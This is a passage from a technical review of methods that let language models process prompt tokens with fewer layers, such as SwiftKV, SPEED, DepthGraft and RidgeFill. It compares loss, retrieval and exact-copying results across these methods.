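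Such large values are also common for this kind of readout, called the logit lens. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) applied it to every layer of 50 models and found a median divergence of 3.0 bits per byte between neighbouring layers, or about 8 nats per token at four bytes per token. By comparison, the final predictions of different types of models differed by only 2.2 bits per byte.

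A fairer test would train a readout for each layer. The usual method, the tuned lens, fits a linear map and an offset for each layer so that the output matrix gives probabilities close to the model's final ones (*LLM Microscope*, 2025). *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) uses it because its readings are more faithful, particularly in early layers. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on multiple-choice science questions, a trained linear probe recovers the answer at much earlier layers than the logit lens does.

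Training does not make the deep layers unnecessary, though. *Darkness Visible* (2026) measured how often each lens ranks the correct next token first in a 12-layer model. After the ninth layer, the logit lens was right 22.7% of the time and the tuned lens 29.7%. The tuned lens gained about five percentage points between the eighth and ninth layers, so its accuracy was still rising quickly three-quarters of the way through the model. A more elaborate trained exit might do better than the tuned lens, which is only a linear map.

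Ma and colleagues did not test a trained exit. Their one-layer removals are the nearest substitute, because all the layers above the removed one can still convert the hidden state into a form the output matrix can use. This advantage shrinks near the top and disappears at the last layer. In the deep layers, those removals were at least five times as harmful for the continuation as for the prompt. This ratio is a more credible measure of the asymmetry than the factor of 70.

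Neither the output matrix nor the deep layers' key and value matrices were trained to read the split layer's hidden state, yet only the early exit breaks down. This does not prove that the hidden state holds less of the information needed for prediction than of the information needed for storage. An error in the output matrix's input goes directly into the prediction, while an error in a stored entry is averaged with many others, and the deep layers can still correct for it.

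### Copying an identifier

A model can lose most of the prompt details stored in its recurrent layers while its average loss rises by only 0.07 nats. In a separate experiment on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Ma and colleagues altered the matrices in all 36 recurrent layers at the end of the prompt. They kept only the part of each matrix along one fixed direction, which accounts for most of the matrix's squared size but contains little information about the prompt. The discarded part contained most of what the layer had stored. The loss on the next 512 tokens rose by only 0.067 nats, less than the 0.074 from skipping deep layers. The attention layers still had their own record of the prompt, and the matrices mostly serve as short-term memory, but the result shows that average loss depends only weakly on what a model stores about the prompt.

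They therefore added a copying probe. They hid one sentence in 4,000 to 16,000 tokens of web text, stating that a certain record "is filed under the identifier", followed by a random code of 36 characters. The model then had to reproduce the code exactly. At the chosen splits, still without training, four of the five models copied almost as many codes as their originals:

| Model | Original | Deep layers skipped for the prompt |
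|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 297 of 300 | 290 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 1,500 of 1,500 | 1,498 |
| Kimi-Linear | 1,497 of 1,500 | 1,500 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 595 of 600 | 530 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super | 1,496 of 1,500 | 1,494 |

GLM-5.3-Flash copied only 269 codes when split at layer 27 instead of 31, although its average loss was only 0.01 nats higher. A copy succeeds only if every token is right, so small errors compound, as they do in long replies. With 20 tokens per code, a 3% chance of error per token would ruin 46% of the copies. The rule required each model to copy at least three quarters of the codes its original could copy, which excluded layer 27 for GLM-5.3-Flash. The table therefore does not show how well copying works at other depths.

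### Training the storage step

Ma and colleagues then trained emitters, their term for copies of the part of a deep layer that stores a token. In an attention layer, this part is mainly the normalisation and the key and value matrices. In a recurrent layer, it also includes the components that set the write strength and decay. Each emitter starts with the deep layer's weights but takes the split layer's hidden state as input. In all the models except GLM-5.3-Flash, the input is a compressed version of that state.

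The original model's weights stayed fixed. Training used 600 million tokens, followed in most cases by one or two rounds of about 150 million each. It mainly reduced the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. With the emitters, the divergence fell to between 0.004 and 0.032 nats per token. In Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, it fell from 0.093 without training to 0.010.

The stored memories were still quite different from the originals. Above the first skipped layer, the squared error in the attention entries was 2% to 79% of their squared length. In the recurrent matrices, it averaged 20% to 52%. Before training, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning's matrices had an error of 129%, so matrices of zeros would have been closer to the correct ones. The error in what later tokens read from them was only 33%, so much of the error was evidently in parts of the matrices that later tokens hardly use.

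An emitter for an attention layer is a simple projection with no attention or feed-forward step. For prompt tokens, these projections and the recurrent updates replace 8 to 19 full layers. This is strong evidence that, at these depths, the split layer's hidden state already contains most of what the deep layers need to store about a token, in an easily usable form.

### The exams

Ma and colleagues tested the original and modified models on eleven exams, using the same questions and random seeds. This gave 66 comparisons, with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next counted twice because it was tested at two levels of numerical precision. The modified models also stored their recurrent matrices in compressed form while writing, so the scores reflect both changes together. In 63 of the 66 comparisons, the modified model scored above the original or within two standard errors of it.

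If the changes had no effect, about 1.5 comparisons would fall below that range by chance, so the three that did are not alarming. But the criterion is loose where the scores are noisy. For Kimi-Linear on AIME, a set of 60 competition math problems, the standard error was 2.5 points, so a drop of five points would have counted as a match. The average difference over all 66 comparisons is more informative, and it is close to zero. It is about −0.1 points without four results on RULER, a long-prompt test. The original Qwen models scored lower on those four because they sometimes returned empty replies.

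In most of these exams, the models reason at length before answering, except for Kimi-Linear, which has no separate thinking mode. As with GSM8K under POP, this reasoning lets them restate the problem in tokens that pass through every layer. RULER depends more on the prompt, because it hides facts in texts of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and Ma and colleagues ran it without extended reasoning. The modified models' average RULER scores fell by at most 0.7 points, but averages can hide copying errors. In RULER's two identifier tasks at 128,000 tokens, the original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next made no mistakes, while the modified versions got between 1 and 5 of 100 wrong.

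The exams don't include a run with fewer layers for the reply, so they show only that prompt tokens can do without full processing in the deep layers. The evidence that generated tokens need that processing comes from the one-layer removals and the early exit.

### Varying the number of passes

A looped model uses the same layers repeatedly. Huang and colleagues' models have one opening layer, a core of two layers that runs several times, and one closing layer before the output matrix. If the core runs five times, a token goes through 1 + 2 × 5 + 1 = 12 layers, although the model has weights for only four.

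This design avoids two problems with removing layers. Running fewer passes reduces computation but still uses every learned weight, so the model can't fail because it has lost a layer with a particular skill. Training also varied the number of passes at random, so the closing layer learned to predict after different numbers of passes. An early exit from a looped model is therefore closer to the trained exit that the hybrid experiment lacked.

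The obstacle is the KV cache, because each pass normally stores its own keys and values, and the third pass of a later token reads what the third pass stored for earlier tokens. If the prompt had only two passes, a reply token's third pass would have no prompt entries to read. Huang and colleagues instead keep only the entries from the prompt's final pass and let every pass of a later token read those. This also shrinks the cache from 12 sets of keys and values to four.

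Passes can share a cache if the hidden states settle. A state z has settled when F(z) = z, where F is one pass through the core. The stored entries are then nearly the same whichever late pass produced them. In a model with 100 million parameters, trained with an average of five passes, 99.7% of tokens reached a point after which their hidden state changed by less than 1% on each further pass, up to the 64th. With five passes, sharing the cache raised perplexity by at most 0.85% in models trained with varying numbers of passes. In a model with 1.6 billion parameters that was always trained with five passes, sharing the cache cut the GSM8K score from 50.6% to 21.2%.

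### The grid of prompt and reply depths

Huang and colleagues tested two models with 100 million parameters, one trained with an average of five passes and the other with 25. They ran each model at all 64 combinations of eight prompt depths and eight reply depths, which ranged from 1 to 32 passes. Each test text had a prompt of 1,024 tokens and a fixed continuation of 512, and they measured the average loss per token in nats.

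Using more than five passes for the prompt changed the loss by at most 0.01 nats, whatever the reply depth, even in the model trained with an average of 25 passes. Reply depth mattered far more. In the same model, raising it from one pass to ten lowered the loss from 3.47 to 1.82, and so the perplexity from 32 to about 6.

Part of that gain may come from better storage, because extra reply passes also improve the entries stored for continuation tokens, which later tokens use. But if five passes are enough to store a prompt token, they are probably enough to store a continuation token too. Gains beyond five reply passes would then come mainly from prediction. Training also averaged 25 passes and probably rarely stopped after one or two, so the poor scores at those depths partly reflect how little the model was trained there.

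### When a small rise in loss hides a large failure

The grid shows only loss. Huang and colleagues also report task scores when the prompt gets fewer than five passes and the reply always gets five. These results are for their largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage. The average covers LAMBADA and six multiple-choice tests.

| Prompt passes | Layers per prompt token | Perplexity | LAMBADA | GSM8K | Average of seven tests |
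|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 3.07 | 55.17 | 47.92 | 60.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.08 | 50.15 | 44.28 | 58.39 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.11 | 39.82 | 33.06 | 54.96 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.31 | 19.35 | 6.22 | 47.98 |

With a single pass for the prompt, perplexity rises by 8%, or 0.075 nats per token, but the GSM8K score falls from 47.92% to 6.22%. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence that a model has read its prompt well. Ma and colleagues set their limit at the same rise in loss, but the models and texts differ, so this result does not show that their hybrids would fail GSM8K without trained emitters.

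The damage also grew with model size. Reducing the number of prompt passes from five to one lowered the seven-test average by 3.6 points at 100 million parameters, 7.9 at 400 million and 12.0 at 1.6 billion. The grid covers only the smallest of these sizes, so five prompt passes may not be enough in a larger model. Huang and colleagues trained each configuration once and report no matching task scores for a full-depth prompt with a shallower reply.

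### A shallow prompt can suit a shallow reply

At the shallowest reply depths, using more passes for the prompt made predictions worse. With two passes for the reply, the model trained with an average of 25 passes had a loss of 2.89 when it used one pass for the prompt and 3.13 when it used five or more.

The likely reason is a mismatch between the stored entries and the passes that read them. In training, all tokens advance together, so a token's first pass reads entries from the other tokens' first pass. With the shared cache, the first pass reads finished entries instead. Further passes can correct the resulting error if each one shrinks it. If each halves it, a quarter remains after two passes and about a thousandth after ten. With only two passes, crude entries can therefore work better than refined ones if they match the pass that reads them.

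The two stages therefore don't have separate, fixed depth requirements. Cutting depth only for the reply gives a loss of 3.13 nats, and cutting it for the prompt as well lowers the loss to 2.89. A reply-only test can overstate the depth needed for prediction, because the mismatch between prompt and reply depth adds to the loss. Here it adds 0.24 nats, which is small compared with the 1.65 nats gained by raising the reply from one pass to ten.

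The same concern applies to prompt-only pruning, where reply tokens pass through every layer but read entries made from shallow hidden states. Emitters reduce this mismatch directly because they are trained mainly to help the deep layers predict well, not to reproduce the original entries.

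## Models trained to read prompts with fewer layers

Ma and colleagues trained small parts of their hybrids to store prompt tokens from a shallow hidden state. Other developers have trained much larger parts of a model, or all of it, to read prompts this way. Training lets prompt tokens skip more layers with less loss of performance, but it may also change what the remaining layers do. The more of a model the developers trained, the weaker its results are as evidence about ordinary models.

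### SwiftKV: retraining under a tenth of the weights

At Snowflake, a data company, customers' prompts are about ten times as long as the replies. In *SwiftKV*, Qiao, Yao and colleagues (2024) aimed to reduce the computation needed to read these prompts. Their method skips layers and fills the cache in the same way as POP. The skipped layers still compute keys and values, but this takes only 2.6 billion of the 302 billion operations per prompt token in Llama-3.1-70B, so skipping half the layers lowers the total to 154 billion.

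Unlike He and colleagues, they then trained the model to use the new entries. They adjusted only the skipped layers' query, key and value matrices, which make up less than 10% of the weights. They used distillation, which trains the altered model to match the original's output probabilities. For Llama-3.1-8B, this took about 680 million tokens and three hours on eight H100 chips.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on five multiple-choice tests, GSM8K, and a version of MMLU with written reasoning.

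| Model | Intact | 25% of layers skipped | 50% skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.47 | 66.55 | 64.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.71 | 73.59 | 72.70 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.31 | 83.83 | 82.98 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 86.6 | not reported | 85.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 78.23 | 77.80 | 77.24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.38 | 76.23 | 69.93 |

With half its layers skipped, Llama-3.1-8B loses an average of 0.6 points on the multiple-choice tests and 2.0 on the two that require written answers. Quality falls off soon after that. With 20 of 32 layers skipped, the average is 66.09%, and MMLU with written reasoning drops from 70.63% to 53.68%. Qwen2.5-14B loses 7.4 points with half its layers skipped. Qiao and colleagues suspect this happens because its hidden states change more between half and three quarters of the way through its layers. None of the seven tests includes questions about a long document, so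 the scores are weak evidence of how well the models read one.

When Qiao and colleagues trained all the weights in the upper half of Llama-3.1-8B, the average score fell from 72.70% to 68.23%. They attribute the drop to damage to the feed-forward steps, where they think the model keeps most of its knowledge. Most of the repair may not need gradient training, since Johnston and Smith used a fitted linear map and came close to SwiftKV's loss on long documents.

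SwiftKV also changes how the model stores its own reply. Each upper layer has only one set of key and value matrices, which take the split layer's output, so the model computes a reply token's upper-layer keys and values from that output too. The token then continues through the remaining layers to predict the next token. With the split at layer 16 of 32, the outputs of layers 17 to 32 are not used to compute the stored keys and values for either the prompt or the reply. This nearly separates a layer's two functions, storing information for later tokens and predicting the next one, and it lowers Llama-3.1-8B's score by one point.

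In another version, all 16 upper layers shared a single set of keys and values instead of having separate entries, and the average was still 70.22%.

### SPEED: no prompt entries in the upper layers

*Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) presents SPEED, a method in which prompt tokens pass through only the first K layers and leave no keys or values in the cache above them. Each reply token passes through every layer. In the first K layers it can attend to the whole prompt, but above that it can attend only to itself, earlier reply tokens and one anchor.

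The anchor is the start-of-sequence token, a marker at the beginning of every input. It keeps its entries in all layers. Because attention is causal, the marker attends only to itself, so its entries are the same for every prompt and carry no information about the text. It absorbs surplus attention weight, which ordinary models often put on the first token. Without it, the upper layers have the same problem as with POP's empty cache. On PopQA, a test of short factual questions, 10.3% of replies ended in a repeating loop when K was 24 and there was no anchor. With the anchor, none did, and the score rose from 18.3 to 27.2, compared with 28.1 for the full-depth model.

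Oh and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of several copies of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on the same 178,502 instruction examples for two epochs. The copies differed only in what their upper layers could attend to. The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Layers for prompt tokens | Without anchor | With anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (full depth) | 51.4 | – |
| 28 | 50.2 | 51.3 |
| 24 | 49.1 | 51.2 |
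| 20 | 48.6 | 49.9 |
| 16 | 44.3 | 45.4 |

When the anchored model processes the prompt with 75% of its layers, its average score is only 0.2 points below the full-depth model's. This probably understates the loss somewhat, because the average includes a 4.3-point gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Without that test, the average falls by 0.6 points. Instruction following dropped most, from 36.1 to 33.9.

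This result seems to conflict with the collapse that He and colleagues saw in Qwen3-VL-8B when they left the skipped layers' cache empty. Oh and colleagues ran tests that help explain the difference. They took the model fine-tuned at full depth and, without further training, hid the prompt from its upper layers at test time. The first three columns show the percentage of exact matches on questions with supporting documents (NQ is Natural Questions), and the last column scores news summaries by their similarity to a reference.

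| Version | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | NQ | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth | 55.4 | 78.3 | 47.6 | 24.7 |
| 28 layers, no adaptation | 55.3 | 77.5 | 48.1 | 20.8 |
| 24 layers, no adaptation | 37.5 | 66.9 | 35.3 | 14.5 |
| 24 layers, adapted, with anchor | 55.4 | 78.9 | 46.3 | 24.6 |
| 16 layers, adapted, with anchor | 29.1 | 37.6 | 22.1 | 22.4 |

Removing prompt entries from the model's top four layers barely reduces performance, except on summarisation. Hiding the prompt from the top eight layers reduces performance substantially, but fine-tuning recovers nearly all of the loss. He et al. hid the prompt from a third of the layers in a different model, without a start-of-sequence anchor. The versions here that were not fine-tuned may also have lacked the anchor, in which case fine-tuning alone does not explain the recovery.

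Fine-tuning can help because information from the prompt can still reach the upper layers through the reply tokens. A reply token attends to the prompt in layers 1 to 24, where the prompt's entries are intact, and its hidden state carries the information into layer 25. An ordinary model has learned to retrieve information from the prompt again from layer 25 up, and fine-tuning trains it to retrieve what it needs earlier.

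The reply tokens also pass information to each other in the upper layers. Oh and colleagues also blocked this, so that a reply token in layers 25 to 32 could attend only to itself and the anchor, and the average score fell from 51.2 to 47.2. Attention in the deep layers is therefore still useful to this model, although the model no longer needs it to read the prompt.

When the model processes the prompt with only 16 layers, its average score over eleven benchmarks drops by 12%, but its HotpotQA score drops by almost half. As with POP, answering questions from documents requires more layers for the prompt than most standard tests do.

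### Where a full-depth model looks at its prompt

To find out why 24 layers suffice and 16 do not, Oh and colleagues studied the full-depth model as it wrote. For each layer, they measured how reply tokens distribute their attention over the user's text, using the entropy:

H = −Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the share of this attention that goes to prompt token i. H is 6.9 if a reply token attends equally to 1,000 prompt tokens and zero if it attends to only one, so a low entropy means that attention is concentrated on a few tokens. They also measured how sharply the path of hidden states bends from one token to the next, and took a straight path as a sign that the model's representation of the text has settled.

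| Task | Most selective layer | Straightest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 15 | 19 |
| Coding | 3 | 19 |
| Reasoning | 14 | 18 |
| Knowledge | 13 | 17 |
| Instructions | 15 | 19 |

A cut at layer 16 comes just after the most selective layers and before the paths are straightest, while a cut at layer 24 comes well after both. For coding, the most selective layer is much lower, and scores hardly fell even with 16 layers. The total amount of attention to the prompt is a worse guide to where to cut, because for reasoning and knowledge questions it peaks in the first layer, where the model attends broadly without selecting much.

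The pattern fits the scores, but it is only a correlation across five groups of tasks, and it is unreliable for individual prompts. For instruction following, the gap between the two layers averaged 0.4 layers across examples, with a standard deviation of 8.6. The unadapted model's losses at 24 layers also show that a layer can still depend on the prompt when an earlier layer is more selective.

SPEED has a practical advantage over methods that fill the cache, such as POP and SwiftKV. With a prompt of 128,000 tokens and K at 24, it reads 1.33 times as fast, about the same as the other two at that depth. It also writes 1.22 times as fast because the upper layers don't have to read a long list of prompt entries at each step, while POP and SwiftKV showed no gain in writing speed.

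### Designs that separate storing from predicting

A developer who trains a model from scratch can build the shortcut into its architecture. The idea goes back to YOCO ("You Only Cache Once"), which Sun, Dong and colleagues proposed in 2024. In the notation of Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthGraft*, every layer above a boundary layer n uses that layer's keys and values:

Kℓ = Kₙ, Vℓ = Vₙ for every layer ℓ above n

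The cache is complete once layer n has stored its keys and values, so every prompt token except the last can stop there. This involves no approximation, because the model was trained to work this way.

This changes what the upper layers learn. Training shapes the output of every layer above the boundary only for prediction, whereas in an ordinary model this is true only of the last layer. The division of labour that POP looks for in ordinary models is built into this network.

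Sharing keys and values between layers is not enough to let prompt tokens stop early. In some designs, each layer shares them with its neighbour, which saves memory. But layers near the top still compute new keys and values, so the prompt has to pass through almost every layer.

### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

The largest of these models is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) announced on September 10. It has 552 billion parameters, not counting a separate lookup memory, and uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), attributes this difference to agents, whose frequent tool calls produce a lot of text for the model to read.

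DeepSeek calls the first 20 of the model's 40 layers a causal encoder and the other 20 a decoder. In the general form of this design, each decoder layer computes its keys and values by applying its own matrices to the output of layer 20. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) points out that this saves no memory by itself, because every layer still has its own cache. DeepSeek's model saves memory because only the first decoder layer computes keys and values for the whole text and the other 19 reuse them, much as in YOCO.

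Unlike in YOCO as described above, every layer also has a second, local form of attention, which covers the last 128 tokens and uses keys and values from the layer's own input. The decoder layers therefore need local keys and values for the end of the prompt before they can start the reply. Computing these exactly would mean running 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens through the decoder, since each layer's window reaches another 128 tokens back. DeepSeek runs only the last 128 and reports a negligible effect on the replies. It also simulated this shortcut in the later stages of training. SGLang, a program for serving language models, uses the same scheme, running the first 21 layers on all tokens and the other 19 on at most the last 128 (LMSYS, 2026).

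In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, 99,872 thus skip almost half the model's layers. The last 128, which often include the user's question, go through all of them. The model is therefore evidence that fewer layers are enough for reading long background material, but it is weaker evidence that they are enough for reading instructions.

DeepSeek's report is also weak evidence about how much the shortcut reduces performance. It describes performance as comparable to a baseline without the shortcut, but gives no figures for that comparison. Its published scores compare the finished model with earlier ones, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that also differ in size, training data and several other parts of the design. The scores do show that a model can read prompts this way and still perform about as well as the best open models on math and competitive programming.

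### DepthGraft against matched full-depth models

Qin and colleagues provide the controlled comparison that DeepSeek's report lacks. In their design, DepthGraft, the last third of the layers mix keys and values from two earlier layers:

Kℓ = a₁ ⊙ Kₛ + a₂ ⊙ Kₘ

Here, s is the layer two thirds of the stack below ℓ, m is the layer one third of the stack below ℓ, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. The weights a₁ and a₂ are learned, and values follow the same rule with their own weights. In a 24-layer model, layer 20 uses the entries of layers 4 and 12. Prompt tokens skip the last third of the layers.

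DepthGraft had a higher average over twelve tests than ordinary models trained on the same data at all six sizes compared, from 0.5 to 16 billion parameters. The gap was 0.75 points at the smallest size and 3.61 at the largest (47.04 against 43.43). After further training on long texts, DepthGraft also did better on RULER, averaging 82.4 against 76.2 at 32,000 tokens. It did worse on one RULER task, which asks for several hidden facts at once, scoring 76.5 against 87.8.

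The models that read the prompt with fewer layers did better. To find out why, Qin and colleagues trained other designs at the largest size and averaged their scores on seven of the tests.

| Keys and values of the upper layers | Prompt can stop early | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Their own (ordinary model) | no | 42.38 |
| From a neighbouring layer | no | 38.05 |
| From one boundary layer (YOCO) | yes | 43.33 |
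| From the first layer and a boundary layer (FusedKV) | yes | 45.64 |
| Copied from the first third, no training signal back | yes | 42.86 |
| Copied from the first third | yes | 45.30 |
| Mixed from the first and middle thirds (DepthGraft) | yes | 47.56 |

The two versions that copy from the first third differ only in training. In one, the deep layers' errors adjust the shallow keys and values those layers use. When Qin and colleagues blocked that signal in the other version, nearly all of the gain disappeared. They conclude that the extra signal improves the shallow layers by pushing keys towards a few directions useful for lookup and values towards more varied content.

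The blocked version is more informative because its deep layers had to use keys and values from the first third of the network that training had not adapted for them. It still scored slightly above the ordinary model. Deep layers trained with keys and values from shallow layers evidently lose little, at least at this scale and on these tests.

### What carries over to ordinary models

None of this proves that an ordinary model already reads its prompt with its lower layers alone. Suppose an ordinary model resolves a pronoun in the prompt at layer 28, and the reply depends on the result. After training with a cut at layer 24, the model might resolve the pronoun at layer 20 instead, or while processing the reply tokens. It would then score as well as before, even though the original model needed layer 28 to read the prompt.

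Models trained from scratch are the weakest evidence about how ordinary models read prompts, because they are not modified versions of an ordinary model. DepthGraft's gains even suggest that its shallow layers store something different from those of an ordinary model. SPEED's main results have a similar weakness, since fine-tuning changed all the weights, including those of the layers that read the prompt. Its unadapted runs provide more direct evidence, but the results are mixed. The ordinary fine-tuned model made little use of prompt entries in layers 29 to 32, but it relied on those in layers 25 to 28.

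SwiftKV supports a stronger conclusion because it leaves the lower layers unchanged, so the hidden state at the split is exactly the one the original model computes. Any information the retrained matrices extract from that state was therefore there before the retraining, in a form that a single matrix can extract. For Llama-3.1-8B, the state after layer 16 already contains nearly everything about a prompt that the upper layers need for these seven tests. Ma and colleagues' emitters support the same conclusion for their hybrids. But the original upper layers may have used more information about the prompt. Qiao and colleagues also retrained the queries, so the new layers may use different information.

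Training can sometimes make up for a cut of this size even when the cut affects writing as well as reading. Nemotron-51B, a pruned version of Llama-3.1-70B, does 28% less computation per prompt token and also uses fewer weights when writing. After training on 40 billion tokens, it averages 82.78% on SwiftKV's tests, almost the same as the 82.98% that SwiftKV averages when it skips half the layers for the prompt.

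SwiftKV reached its score with less than a fortieth of the training tokens and with most of the weights fixed. The contrast is sharper for Qwen2.5-14B. DarwinLM, a version pruned by 40% for every token and trained on 10 billion tokens, scores 1.90% on GSM8K, while SwiftKV with half the layers skipped scores 79.30%. Some of that gap probably comes from answer format. DarwinLM scores about 12% on MMLU, well below guessing, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form.

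These pruned models also differ from SwiftKV in their training data and in which parts are missing. A fair test would apply SwiftKV's training to a model that reads the prompt at full depth and skips the same layers only when writing the reply.

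## Where reading with fewer layers fails: exact copying and retrieval

A model can skip most of its upper layers for a prompt, predict ordinary text almost as well as before, and still be unable to return a number from the prompt. He et al. saw a sign of this on HotpotQA, where Qwen3-VL-8B lost almost half its score when it skipped half its layers for the prompt. Independent researchers Johnston and Smith measured such failures at length in their November 2026 preprint on RidgeFill, their method of filling the cache with fitted linear maps.

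### Four ways to treat the skipped layers

Johnston and Smith compared an exact run, in which the prompt passes through every layer, with runs that skipped some layers. They handled the skipped layers' cache in three ways: leaving it empty, filling it with a copied state as POP does, and filling it with their own fitted estimate.

In every condition, the last 4,096 prompt tokens and the whole reply pass through all the layers. The main comparison uses a shallow split, after 12 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B and after 13 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. Prompt tokens before the last 4,096 skip nearly two thirds of the layers, about twice as many as in POP. In Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model, the skipped recurrent layers update their matrices from the same copied or estimated input.

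To fit the estimate, they run the intact model over sample text. For each token t, they record the hidden state at the split, xₜ, and the true input to a deeper layer, yₜ. Ridge regression then finds the matrix A and vector b that minimise:

Σₜ ‖yₜ − (A xₜ + b)‖² + α ‖A‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large entries in A, so that the map does not fit accidents of the sample text. The solution needs no step-by-step training. If the rows of X and Y hold the recorded states after subtracting their means, then:

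A = YᵀX (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹

b = mean of y − A × mean of x

Suppose each state were a single number, and three tokens had x values of −1, 0 and 1 and y values of −2, 0 and 2. Then A = 4/(2 + α), which is 2 without a penalty (α = 0) and 1.6 with α = 0.5. In the real models, each state has 4,096 numbers, and every deeper layer gets its own A and b. For Llama-3.1-8B, the fit used about 835,000 tokens from 71 documents and took 24 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

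The map treats each token separately, but in the intact model, prompt tokens keep attending to other prompt tokens in the upper layers. Suppose those layers connect "the company" to a name in another paragraph. The map's estimate for "the company" can include that name only if the lower layers have already made the connection. Johnston and Smith prove, for a simplified attention layer, that no map from a token's own state can reproduce the layer's output on every prompt.

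### Why average loss misses the damage

Their retrieval test uses RULER's hidden facts, called needles. They count only samples whose needles all come before the last 4,096 tokens, because a later needle would have exact entries and test nothing. They also measure how much the loss rises at the end of long documents, both on new tokens, which do not continue a repeated phrase, and on distance-dependent tokens. A token is distance-dependent if the intact model's loss on it rises by more than 2 nats when the model sees only the last 4,096 tokens.

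The retrieval scores below are percentages for prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The losses are increases over the intact model's loss, in nats per token.

| Model | Condition | Retrieval | Loss, new tokens | Loss, distance-dependent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | exact | 99.6 | 0 | 0 |
| | nothing stored | 0.0 | 1.591 | 5.401 |
| | copied state | 11.6 | 0.505 | 2.223 |
| | fitted estimate | 60.7 | 1.006 | 3.271 |
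| Qwen3-8B | exact | 98.7 | 0 | 0 |
| | nothing stored | 0.0 | 0.243 | 3.072 |
| | copied state | 44.0 | 0.026 | 1.833 |
| | fitted estimate | 93.7 | 0.044 | 1.434 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | exact | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| | nothing stored | 0.0 | 0.046 | 2.760 |
| | copied state | 80.4 | 0.023 | 1.548 |
| | fitted estimate | 83.6 | 0.024 | 1.201 |

On Qwen3-8B, the copied state has a slightly lower loss on new tokens than the fitted estimate, but it retrieves less than half as many needles. When Qwen3.5-9B has nothing stored in its upper layers for the earlier text, its loss on new tokens rises by only 0.046 nats, but it retrieves no needles.

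The average loss barely reflects this because few tokens depend on distant text. In the 126 documents used for Llama, only 467 of roughly 60,000 scored tokens were distance-dependent. Adding a nat of loss to each of those 467 would raise the average by less than 0.01 nats. Ma and colleagues added their copying probe for a similar reason.

Better retrieval can also come with higher loss. On Llama, the fitted estimate retrieves about five times as many needles as the copied state, yet has higher loss on both groups of tokens. Much of the higher loss comes from very long documents. The fitted estimate did worse than storing nothing on 32 of the 36 documents with 64,000 tokens or more, and on none of the 90 shorter ones. This may be partly because its longest sample document had only about 28,000 tokens, but Johnston and Smith have not tested longer sample documents.

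Llama's retrieval score also falls with prompt length, from 79.8% at 8,000 tokens to 30.3% at 64,000. Its gain over the copied state is therefore smaller when the test includes 64,000-token prompts, at 39.7 points (9.7% to 49.4%) compared with 49.1 points for prompts of up to 32,000 tokens.

Retrieval tests can also be too easy. An early configuration for Qwen3.8-27B found all 96 needles in the researchers' own tests, but only 8 of 20 on one harder RULER task and 6 of 20 on another. The original model found all 20 on both tasks.

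### Right number, wrong last digit

The failures are often small. In an early test on a modified version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Johnston and Smith hid seven-digit numbers in long prompts. The model with fitted estimates returned 17 wrong numbers. In 13 of these cases, it had found the right number but got only the last digit wrong, returning 4729999 instead of 4729995, for example.

In a second run with a clearer answer format, the intact model returned every number, and the altered model returned 26 of the 36 whose attention keys and values were approximate. With exact keys and values for all tokens containing digits, which were 2% to 6% of the prompt, the altered model returned all 36. When three to ten times as many extra tokens at the end of the prompt were fully processed instead, it returned 28.

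Copying also fails for strings other than digits. With the split after 12 layers, Llama-3.1-8B returned none of 44 hexadecimal identifiers, while the intact model returned all of them. Exact entries for digits also helped little or not at all when the needles were names and phrases. These were small development tests, but *KVFetch* (2026) reports a similar pattern when a program deletes cached tokens to save memory. The model reproduced an average of 31.3 tokens of a hidden string with a full cache, but stopped matching after 5.4 with one deletion method.

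Approximate entries can also make a model copy more. The last 512 tokens of one source-code document repeated earlier text word for word, but Qwen3.8-27B predicted them worse than uniform guessing would, with a loss of 14.37 nats per token. With RidgeFill, which skips layers, its loss was 0.005.

### Keys, values and recurrent matrices

To locate the errors, Johnston and Smith spliced exact keys into all the skipped attention layers in place of the approximate ones, left everything else approximate, and measured how much of the added loss on new tokens disappeared. They then did the same with the values, and with both together. A negative figure means the splice increased the loss.

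| Model | Exact keys | Exact values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 88% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26% | 52% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | −222% | −5% | 99% |

Using exact keys raised Llama's retrieval from 60.7% to 99.1%, while using exact values raised it only to 79.6%. Llama's main problem is therefore directing attention to the right tokens. About half of the error in the keys is in their length. Rescaling the approximate keys by a ratio measured on the fully processed tokens at the end of the prompt halved the added loss.

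Key length matters because attention weights depend exponentially on the dot product of query and key. If a needle has a score of 10 and 4,000 other tokens have a score of 0, the needle gets 85% of the attention. If its key is 20% too short, its score falls to 8 and it gets 43%. The two Qwen models normalise their keys to a standard length, and rescaling helped them little.

In Qwen3.5-9B, more of the error comes from the values than from the keys. The 8% of the error that remains after both splices comes from the recurrent layers, whose matrices stayed approximate. The model's added loss was only 0.024 nats before splicing, and there are no retrieval scores for its splices.

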